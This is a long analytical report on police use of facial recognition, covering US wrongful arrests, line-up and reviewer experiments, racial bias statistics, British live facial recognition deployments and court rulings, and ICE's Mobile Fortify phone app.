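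Florida had him extradited. He spent more than 50 days in jail according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), or nearly three months according to the ACLU. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his time sheets showed he had been at work in North Carolina. They maintained that the match and two eyewitnesses had given police probable cause.

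In September 2026 reporters described a third case, involving a 38-year-old father they call Nick. A deputy had arrested him in an operation against people who approach children online, and a court kept him away from his daughter for a time. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts his financial loss at $45,000. A police report survived even though a judge had ordered it erased.

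*She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy relied on facial recognition instead of investigating fully. The prosecutor's office did not add her to its list of officers whose testimony is open to doubt, because the list covers dishonesty and arrests, not mistakes.

### How many cases there are

Published counts differ mainly because new cases keep appearing. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests as of March 2026. Soon afterwards, Yu and Wessler named 14 people in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, and by June the ACLU's figure was 15. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Dillon the fifteenth, but he was already among the 14. The fifteenth person was Richardson, and Nick brings the total to 16. Minor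 (2026), in *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*, gives a count of more than two dozen, far above the number in the lawsuit.

The total also depends on which cases are counted. The ACLU's 14 do not include Harvey Murphy, who was arrested for a robbery in Houston and sued in 2024, blaming the arrest on a retailer's facial recognition search. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, and a court convicted him, but he has always maintained that the software picked the wrong man.

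The true number is almost certainly higher, because defendants do not always learn that police used the technology. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with her name. Police in two of the three counties that charged her heard only that somebody had "recognized" her, and according to Yu and Wessler, none of the forces told the court about the search.

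Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because no one has checked how many other arrests made after facial recognition searches were also wrong. The sixteen known mistakes nationwide would be a tiny share of all such arrests. New York's police alone made 2,878 in five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Why a line-up can repeat the computer's mistake

Police traditionally suspect someone for a reason unrelated to their face, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If that suspect is innocent, they will usually look no more like the culprit than the fillers (the other people in the lineup) do, so a witness who picks them gives police independent evidence. A facial recognition search selects someone because they look like the culprit. Police then choose fillers who resemble that person, so even an innocent suspect will usually look more like the culprit than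 the fillers do, and an honest witness with a fairly good memory may pick them. The search result and the witness's choice then rest on the same resemblance, although they seem to be two separate pieces of evidence.

Argueta and colleagues tested whether this gets worse as galleries grow. They used police photographs of Black men from a collection called MORPH. Karl Ricanek, who led the Wilmington project on trans people's videos, had helped assemble it. They chose eight men to play the culprit. For each man, they removed him from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photographs, searched each gallery for his face, and took the top result, which gave them three innocent lookalikes per culprit.

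The participants were 104 students. Each student learned a culprit's face by studying one photograph of him, then sorting eight others into pictures of him and pictures of other men. After a minute's break, they saw a line-up of six photographs, one at a time. The line-up contained either the culprit or one of his lookalikes, along with the same five fillers. Each student did this for six culprits.

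| Person in the line-up | Picked him | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 photographs | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the largest gallery, students picked the innocent lookalike about 20 per cent of the time and the average filler 8.5 per cent of the time. Picking a filler is also a mistake, but it doesn't lead to an arrest because police know the fillers are innocent.

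The figures can also show how much a pick proves. Students picked the culprit about 2.7 times as often as they picked the largest gallery's lookalike (54.9 divided by 20.2). Suppose that a search result has a 10 per cent chance of being the right person, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then:

odds after the pick = (1/9) × (54.9/20.2) ≈ 0.30

That makes the probability of guilt about 23 per cent, so the person is still probably innocent. After a search of 500 photographs, the same pick would make it about 43 per cent. If other evidence had already made guilt as likely as innocence, a pick after the largest search would raise the probability of guilt to 73 per cent. This is a good argument for Indiana's rule that the other evidence must come first.

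The study used only eight culprits, and students who have just handled photographs of a man are not like the victim of a robbery. The largest gallery came from a later version of MORPH than the other two, and two of the culprits changed between the two halves of the experiment, so gallery size may not explain the whole difference in results. The results barely changed between the galleries of 500 and 5,000. Students who chose someone were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10), but the difference from the smallest gallery could be due to chance. But Michigan's police searched a gallery about 2,000 times larger than the study's largest, and the closest lookalike in it would probably look even more like the culprit.

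### How well people catch false matches

Police forces often rely on an officer or analyst to reject wrong candidates before a line-up. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this kind of check with 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of portraits that one of four commercial algorithms had found similar. Nine pairs showed different people and three showed the same person. The pairs of different people fell into three groups, according to how strict a threshold the software would need to tell the two people apart.

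Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the loosest group and 21 per cent in the strictest. A stricter threshold removes the more obvious false matches and leaves pairs of people who look alike. Still, a threshold a hundred times stricter removes about 99 of every 100 false matches, which far outweighs the reviewers' difficulty with those that remain. An investigative search with no threshold doesn't have this benefit, and a large gallery can still fill the list with close lookalikes.

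The algorithms were about equally accurate, but reviewers missed nearly twice as many of the hardest false matches with one as with another. A police force that compares only accuracy scores would not notice this difference.

The volunteers saw sharp, evenly lit portraits and weren't told the software's result, whereas a police reviewer usually sees a poor still and knows that the software has returned a possible match. Training might help, but Argueta and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which professional examiners, choosing from eight candidates, were right only about 70 per cent of the time. In another experiment, longer candidate lists led examiners to make more false identifications and miss more correct matches.

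### Error rates by race and sex

The largest official study of these differences is still NIST's from 2019, which tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Among US police photographs, false matches were most frequent for Native Americans. Women were typically falsely matched two to five times as often as men. In one-to-many searches of police photographs, Black women had the most false matches, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any difference between groups.

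Newer software makes fewer mistakes overall, but its error rates still differ between groups, as NIST's recent figures for older Nigerian women and young Polish men show. Biometric Update notes that the accuracy of the top-ranked algorithms now differs very little between groups. That helps only if police buy those algorithms, and the tests mostly use better pictures than a shop camera produces. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the differences may be larger, and harder to measure, with poor images.

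The make-up of a gallery can produce unequal results even when the software is unbiased. Argueta and colleagues explain that the difficulty of a search depends mainly on how many people in the gallery share the suspect's demographic group. If police have arrested a disproportionate number of Black men, the gallery will contain more potential lookalikes for a Black suspect.

In Britain, police search photographs taken in custody through the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the search software by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the gallery returned a candidate anyway. At one setting it found large differences:

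| Person searched for | Searches with a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The Guardian reported that police leaders had learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the change. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no significant bias in tests, and planned to try it in 2026.

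In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton. The Guardian reported that a search had matched him to footage of a burglar in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, where he had never been. He spent nearly ten hours in custody. Choudhury said the burglar looked about ten years younger and had no beard. The force said officers had compared the images themselves after the match, but they did not catch the error, and there was no line-up.

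Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph, which made the later arrest possible. One case cannot show that the software's higher error rate for Asian people caused the match, but this is the kind of mistake we would expect from the laboratory's figures.

### The police argument that a match is only a lead

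Police forces argue that a search produces a lead that officers must then investigate, much like an anonymous tip. The Jacksonville Beach force's rules describe results as "strictly investigative leads". The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, defending its work in Richardson's case, called the software one tool among many. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treated possible matches as probable cause. On this view, banning the searches would lose useful leads because some officers failed to investigate them properly. The Federation of American Scientists gives examples of the searches' value, including a 2023 operation in which the FBI and a child-protection organisation identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers.

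The known cases largely support the claim that police skipped investigation. In most of them, police already had, or could easily have found, evidence suggesting that they were arresting the wrong person.

| Person | Police force | Time held | What pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 10 days | DNA and fingerprints, which police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | 3 days | Tattoos covering his arms |
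| Trevis Williams | New York | About 2 days | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Nearly 6 months | Lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | 6 months | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | At least 50 days | Time sheets from his job in North Carolina |

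However, police sometimes sought evidence beyond the match. In Richardson's case they had two eyewitnesses, and in Woodruff's the victim identified her. Officers told to corroborate a lead may reasonably think that a line-up does so. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Wessler (2024) argues that such extra steps can make the error worse. The line-up study supports him, at least for large galleries.

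The comparison with an anonymous tip is also too generous. Few officers would tell a judge that a tip was 93 per cent accurate, but a number from a computer can seem scientific, which may explain why the officers ignored so much contrary evidence. Dillon became a suspect only because of the search, though careful detective work would have cleared him.

A general warning is too weak. Jacksonville Beach already had one when it sought Dillon's arrest, but its rules did not specify what evidence officers needed before a line-up or a warrant. Detroit's and Indiana's rules do, and they still let police use searches to generate leads. How well these rules work depends on what counts as independent evidence. A phone record or a fingerprint qualifies, but an officer's opinion that two photographs look alike should not.

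### Who the known victims are

Most of the 16 are Black. When Woodruff came forward in 2023, she was the sixth person, and the first woman, known to have been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition search. The ACLU noted that all six were Black. White victims have since become known, including Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams. At least three of the 16 are women. The known cases can't show how far biased software caused the racial pattern, because that pattern also depends on whom police search for, whose photographs they hold and whom they are quick to believe guilty.

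None of the published accounts describes any of the 16, or Choudhury, as trans. This is weak evidence about the risk to trans people, because reporters may not know that someone is trans, or may rightly leave it out. The sample is also small. If 1 per cent of people wrongly arrested in this way were trans, there would be an 85 per cent chance that a group of 16 included none.

Nobody knows whether facial recognition searches falsely match trans people more often than others. NIST does not record whether the people in its tests are trans, and the published results of official British tests give no separate figure for trans people. The Federation of American Scientists says that studies comparing men and women generally ignore gender identity.

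Old photographs may contribute to wrongful arrests. Detroit police used outdated pictures of Williams and Woodruff, and a trans person's old licence photograph may show them before transition. A witness could pick that picture because it resembles the culprit, even if the person now looks different. Students in the line-up experiment often struggled to recognise the same man with a different hairstyle. After a false match, police could also arrest a trans woman under her former name and hold her in a men's jail.

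## Live facial recognition by police in Britain

In live facial recognition, police first choose the people they want to find, then scan everyone who walks past a camera. Most of the searches behind the known wrongful arrests started instead with a picture of a crime. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, reports that British forces scanned 8.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024.

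### From the watchlist to the stop

Officers draw up a new watchlist for each deployment. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists who can be on one in Essex: people wanted by the courts, people suspected of an offence or of being about to commit one, people who would breach bail terms or a court order by being there, missing people at increased risk, and people who may harm themselves or others. Essex watchlists average about 2,000 people.

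Most of the pictures on watchlists are custody photographs, but families supply some of missing relatives. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping custody photographs of people they had released without charge, but according to Wilding, forces were still keeping them more than ten years later. He also found hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12.

During a deployment, cameras on a van or lamppost film the street. The software makes a template of each face and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Essex sets its threshold for a match at 55 on a scale of 1 to 100. Greater Manchester uses another company's software, which has its own scale, and sets its threshold at 0.64.

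According to Greater Manchester's *Equality Impact Assessment* (Middleton and Booth, 2025), the system should automatically delete a passer-by's template at once if no score reaches the threshold. Video can be kept longer. Police in Essex delete their footage within 31 days, so a passer-by's picture can remain for up to a month after their template is deleted.

If a score reaches the threshold, the software sends an alert. An operator compares the two pictures, and an officer in the street decides whether to approach the person. British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR)* (2026), an assessment by the force that polices the railways, states that an alert is not a formal identification and that an officer needs separate legal grounds to arrest anyone.

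### What a sign can do

Police do not ask passers-by for consent, but they put up signs. London's Metropolitan Police describes its deployments as "clearly signposted and highly visible". Signs stop the scanning from being secret and let people object, complain or take another street.

British Transport Police goes further and describes "voluntary participation", with other routes for people who do not consent. Passengers would have a real choice if they saw the sign before they reached the cameras and the other route led to their train. Someone who walks past the sign because they are late, cannot read English or did not notice it has not consented to being scanned. If the sign stands in front of the only entrance, people can avoid the cameras only by staying away.

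People can also cover their faces. Middleton and Booth note that police normally have no power to make people remove clothing just because they are passing the cameras, though a special order can give them that power. Wilding once pulled his T-shirt over his face as he passed a police van in London. He got some odd looks, but nobody stopped him.

Asking everyone in a busy street for consent would be impractical, and a wanted person would refuse. The case for live scanning therefore has to rest on its benefits and on limits to its use rather than on consent.

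### How many faces for each arrest

Police in Essex were widely reported to have scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one arrest per 18,800 faces or so. Jennings gives later totals, up to February 2026: 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests, or about one arrest per 21,600 faces. About a third of the correct alerts led to an arrest. The others were not necessarily failures, because watchlists include missing people and people under court orders who may turn out to be obeying them.

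| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, August 2024 to February 2026 | 2,586,230 | 4 | 120 | 21,600 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 2,700 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly | – |

In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and watched the results remotely, with officers waiting nearby. The force made about eight times as many arrests per face scanned as Essex Police. The figures don't show why, but London may have used longer watchlists, or more wanted people may pass through Croydon's town centre. The railway trial cost £320,000 and did not directly lead to any arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

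*England*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports a much lower arrest rate for London, with 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in the first four months of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the force's own numbers. The Metropolitan Police's April 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, or about 76 a month, which would be about 300 in four months. The Croydon cameras alone averaged 29 arrests a month, and half of that pilot fell in 2026. The figure of 44 may cover only some deployments and is not a sound basis for judging the London force.

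### False alerts by race and place

False alerts are rare. The Metropolitan Police reports 12 from more than three million faces in 2025, about one in 250,000, and says that none led to an arrest. The software has to be strict because it compares each face with every entry on a watchlist. In Southend in October 2024, Essex Police compared 39,401 faces with a watchlist of 1,322, about 52 million comparisons, and got one false alert.

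Officers had loaded a thumbnail of the wanted person instead of the full picture. The force later reran the footage with the threshold lowered to 40, and the software flagged four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, though the pictures were not conclusive. The software had probably missed them the first time because the threshold was higher.

Essex Police had three more false alerts within nine days in August 2025 and paused its deployments. One involved a very poor image, and another had a match score of 55.19, barely over the threshold. In the third, the software mistook a passer-by for a missing child whose picture showed only a side view. That match scored 75.46, so no reasonable threshold would have prevented it.

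Essex Police recorded four false alerts among 2.6 million faces, fewer than a laboratory test would predict. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same supplier's software at Essex's threshold with a watchlist of 18,000, and the software falsely flagged about one passer-by in 5,700. Essex's watchlists are about a ninth as long, which suggests a rate of one in 51,000, or about 50 false alerts among 2.6 million faces. Essex's cameras may have had better conditions than those in the test, or the count of faces may include many people more than once. Operators may also have dismissed some wrong alerts without recording them as false.

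The software's success in recognising people on a watchlist also varies by location. In the laboratory's test, it recognised 93 per cent of those who passed at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84 per cent at Oxford Circus on another.

The evidence on race depends on which error is measured. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55 or above, but found one at 50 and below. In a separate Cambridge University study, 188 actors walked past the cameras. The software correctly picked out Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by about 10 in every 100, and men more often than women. The study found no racial difference in false alerts. Essex paused deployments while it dealt with this result, and its supplier says it has since reduced the gap.

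Most false alerts in London have involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police's annual report for the year to September 2025 recorded ten false alerts, of which eight involved Black people. Even if 40 per cent of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1 per cent of the time. One possible explanation is that the software is biased. Another is that the watchlist contains many Black faces, which would make Black passers-by more likely to resemble someone on it.

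The laboratory had tested the London software in 2023 and found no significant bias at the settings police use. Pete Fussey, a researcher who observed the force's early trials, replied that there was too little data to call the software free of bias. He is right that when errors are this rare, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

### Why police and many of the public support it

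The strongest police argument is the arrests they have made. The Metropolitan Police says that 24 per cent of its 2,100 arrests were for offences linked to violence against women and girls, that more than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders, and that over 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals.

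Police can also use the cameras to check on people already under supervision. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the terms of their orders or registration, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 were not arrested for a breach.

The claims about crime and cost are weaker. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the Croydon area fell 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year, but without a similar area for comparison, nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused. Wilding looked at earlier figures and found that crime had risen in one of the places where the cameras operated and in three of the six neighbouring wards. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for Britain's police chiefs, told a court that traditional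 methods cost 53.9 per cent more per arrest, but that calculation included only officers' hours and not the price of the technology. Wilding's analysis suggests that theft is the most common offence among those arrested.

The Metropolitan Police says about 80 per cent of Londoners support its use of the cameras. Support often comes with conditions. When Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked people what mattered most in regulating police facial recognition, 53 per cent named accuracy, 35 per cent officer training and 33 per cent safeguards against bias (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 police officers, academics and representatives of communities affected by racial bias. All three groups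 that filled in a form on live facial recognition rated it a medium risk, which meant using it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Half of the participants were police, so the result does not measure public opinion, but it shows that people concerned about racism do not always reject the technology outright.

Gikay (2026) argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* that a ban would also have stopped police from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. This is true of field data on alerts and arrests, but the Cambridge study produced a good deal of evidence about bias using actors who had agreed to take part.

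### The Bridges ruling and the equality duty

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras probably scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. This breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because people could not know when the police might scan them. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate. It did not ban the technology, however, and it accepted that the two deployments had been proportionate.

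The court also ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people with protected characteristics, such as race and sex. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The supplier kept the details of its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, because failing to check was enough to breach the duty.

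Police stopped live deployments for nearly two years. The National Physical Laboratory's tests and the forces' equality assessments are largely a response to this ruling.

### Trans people in police equality assessments

Gender reassignment is also a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010. The protection covers anyone who is proposing to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of changing their sex, with or without medical treatment. An employment tribunal ruled in 2020 that this can include nonbinary people, but its decision does not bind other courts.

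Essex, Greater Manchester and British Transport Police discuss trans people in almost the same words in their assessments. They say the software may work less well if a person's face has changed since police took the watchlist picture, which may affect people who are transitioning and people whose gender presentation varies. None gives any test results for trans people. The forces seem to have shared a template, since all three also cite the Amish as an example of people who refuse to be photographed. Sharing wording is not unlawful, but it is poor evidence that each force thought about the trans people it polices.

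All three deal mainly with missed matches. Jennings acknowledges that the cameras might fail to find a missing person whose face has changed, and concludes that "there are no actions that can be undertaken" to prevent this. If the missing person is a trans teenager, police could take the obvious step of asking friends for a recent picture. In the same document, he suggests attaching a warning to the entry of a disabled person whose face has changed, so that operators expect lower accuracy. A similar warning for a trans person could help, but it would also tell every operator that the person was trans.

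British Transport Police is the only one of the three with a special rule. A senior officer, the Gold Commander, must approve adding anyone known to be undergoing gender reassignment to a watchlist. The force also expects officers to consider whether gender reassignment played a part in an alert. The extra approval may prevent careless entries, but it applies only if the police know about the person's transition, and it requires someone to pass that information up the chain of command.

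A correct match can also cause harm. Suppose police arrested a trans woman before she transitioned and she later missed a court date. The system matches her face, and the alert shows an officer her old photograph beside her current face, perhaps with her former name. If the officer calls out that name in the street, friends or colleagues may learn that she is trans. The gender reassignment sections of the three assessments give officers no instructions for this situation.

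Under the Gender Recognition Act 2004, an official who learns of a person's gender history through their work commits an offence by disclosing it without a lawful reason. But this protects only people who have a gender recognition certificate or have applied for one, and there is an exception for preventing or investigating crime. In practice, people would be better protected if officers were told to take them aside, ask what name they use, and confirm the older details out of others' hearing.

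Nobody knows how often this happens. Essex Police plans to review its alerts every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity, but this will not show how the system treats trans people. Recording whether people are trans would mean asking them in the street, so a test with trans volunteers would be better.

### The challenge to the London force

In February 2024, live facial recognition wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him in central London, questioned him for more than 20 minutes and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. An officer who checks such a match may also confuse the two brothers.

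Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's September 2024 policy. Their lawyer argued that its list of permitted locations included most public places in London, so nobody could cross the city without risking a scan. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, which took part in the case, also considered the policy inadequate.

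On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled for the police, holding that the policy was clear enough to limit officers' discretion and complied with the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly. The London force's written policy therefore met the standard that South Wales Police had failed to meet in Bridges's case. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions unanswered. The court was judging whether the rules were clear, and clear rules can still allow a great deal of scanning.

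### Protests, Soho and handheld devices

In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time. It placed cameras in an area of Camden that people were likely to pass through on their way to Unite the Kingdom, a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. South Wales Police had already scanned people near the arms fair protest that Bridges attended in 2018, though Statewatch calls the Metropolitan Police operation the first use at any protest.

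The human rights group Liberty argues that police should never use live facial recognition at protests, because people who expect to be scanned may stay at home. The police could reply that they do not build a list of protesters, because they delete the facial templates of everyone who is not on the watchlist. That is true only if the police follow their own rules, and protesters cannot check whether they do. The fear of being scanned is greater where the state punishes people for attending, as Hungary has tried to do with Pride marches.

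The force also plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Soho has been a centre of gay nightlife for decades. Some visitors have not told their families or employers that they are gay or trans, and may be wary of any police camera there, even one that deletes their template.

The force has also been trialling handheld devices for what it calls operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer points the device at one person rather than scanning a whole crowd. This affects fewer people, but the officer chooses whose face to search, and that choice can reflect the officer's prejudices. The plan became public only after Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, questioned the mayor about it.

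### The government's plan for a new law

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. The government consulted on a new framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November.

The government intends to create a single independent regulator, which could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. A legal code of practice would set standards for every force. The law would also require deployments to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers must believe wanted people could be in the area. Officers could reasonably believe this of almost any busy high street, so the rule will do little to limit deployments unless the code demands evidence about particular people or crimes.

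William Webster, the government's independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator will have enough money. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. A week later, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition.

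The government also promises independent testing of police technology for bias by "age, gender or race", but does not mention gender reassignment. Unless the bill or the code adds it, a supplier could pass every required test without anyone measuring how well its software recognises trans people.

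## Phone face scans by US immigration officers

London's police are still trialling handheld face searches, but US immigration officers have used them in the street since May 2025. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, lets an officer photograph a stranger and search government databases for the face. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which controls the border.

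The public learned of the app on 26 June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked email telling ICE's deportation officers to use it on people they could not identify. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* follows later disclosures. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times, or about 380 times a day.

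### What the app searches and returns

The app first sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which holds pictures of people entering the United States. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search for the prints in IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, lists passport, visa and trusted-traveller photographs among the pictures searched. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching software, and CBP runs it. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE officers only see the results.

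The scan results include a name, a nationality and any deportation order, as Reason's *Don't Want ICE To Scan Your Face* (2025) describes. Just Futures Law warns that officers may also see relatives' details, addresses, phone numbers and vehicle records.

Early reports put the gallery at 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) puts it at 1.2 billion, apparently counting all the databases the app can draw on. A single search may not cover every image.

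The app searches for a match among millions of faces, although DHS describes its purpose as "confirming individuals' identities", which sounds like verification. The same CBP service also checks passengers at airports, under much tighter limits.

| | Airport check | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|
| Faces searched | Usually the passengers on one flight | Hundreds of millions of images |
| Can a US citizen decline? | Yes, by showing documents instead | No |
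| How long CBP keeps a citizen's picture | Up to 12 hours | 15 years |

### Citizens and children in the files

404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* revealed the 15-year retention rule, which comes from an internal DHS privacy analysis dated February 2025. The rule covers citizens and people whose faces matched nothing. The ACLU of Maine points out that these pictures go into the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to build watchlists. Someone whom ICE scans and releases stays on file until the 2040s, while London deletes an innocent passer-by's facial template at once.

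The privacy analysis allows officers to scan people "regardless of citizenship or immigration status", and to scan a target's associates as well as the target. In autumn 2025 masked officers stopped two teenagers on bicycles near a high school in Illinois. One said he was a citizen but had no identification with him, and an officer asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?" ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reports that state lawmakers are concerned about scans of citizens, including children.

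Officers also used the app throughout Operation Metro Surge, a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026 that led to about 4,000 arrests. In an opinion piece, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that Black migrants suffered most from it. The piece concerns race and migration, not gender.

### Wrong names, and papers that disagree with the app

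The best-documented error comes from an Oregon court case in which an officer testified about scanning a woman in custody in 2025. She was handcuffed and looking down, so he moved her to get a picture, and she cried out in pain. The app returned a match to a woman named Maria. Officers called out the name, and when she did not respond, they took another photograph. This time the app returned a different woman. The officer testified that the app did not score the strength of either match, but he still cited a "possible match" as part of his grounds for suspecting her.

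ICE may give a face scan match more weight than a person's documents. LawHelpNY, a legal information service, tells readers that ICE will trust the app even if the person scanned produces a birth certificate. The claim comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. This is an opponent's account of what officials told him, not a published rule, and it does not show how often officers have rejected genuine papers.

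If officers do follow that approach, it is hard to defend. A citizen who has never held a passport or crossed the border may have no photograph in these databases. If so, any match the app returns for them is false, and their birth certificate may be the only evidence on the spot that could correct it.

### The department's account of accuracy

DHS has told journalists that the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold, but it did not disclose the threshold. NEC's software is among the best in NIST's tests, which gives the department some support. But those tests, which use mugshots, allow three false alarms per thousand searches. At that rate, 100,000 scans of people who were not in the databases would produce 300 wrong identities. The number would be lower because many of the people ICE scans are in the databases, but phone pictures of people struggling or looking away are much worse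 than mugshots and would produce more errors.

In its January 2026 inventory, DHS classed Mobile Fortify as "high-impact", meaning that its output can be a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The app had been in use for eight months, but DHS still listed its pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and appeal process as "in-progress", and noted that ICE had not tested or evaluated the matching software itself.

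Government rules required agencies to finish such safeguards by 3 April or stop using the system, FedScoop reported. In July, DHS published an updated inventory that filled in most of the missing information on its high-impact systems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asks in FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* what happened to those systems between April and July. Paperwork completed in July can't show that anyone tested an app properly before officers began relying on it.

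DHS also carried out only a limited privacy review. The February 2025 document is a threshold analysis, an initial check of whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. In a joint letter with other groups, the privacy organisation EPIC (2025) wrote that the analysis found an assessment was required, but that ICE had not done one specifically for the app. According to WIRED, DHS approved Mobile Fortify after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. One of those limits, from 2023, had barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a match alone.

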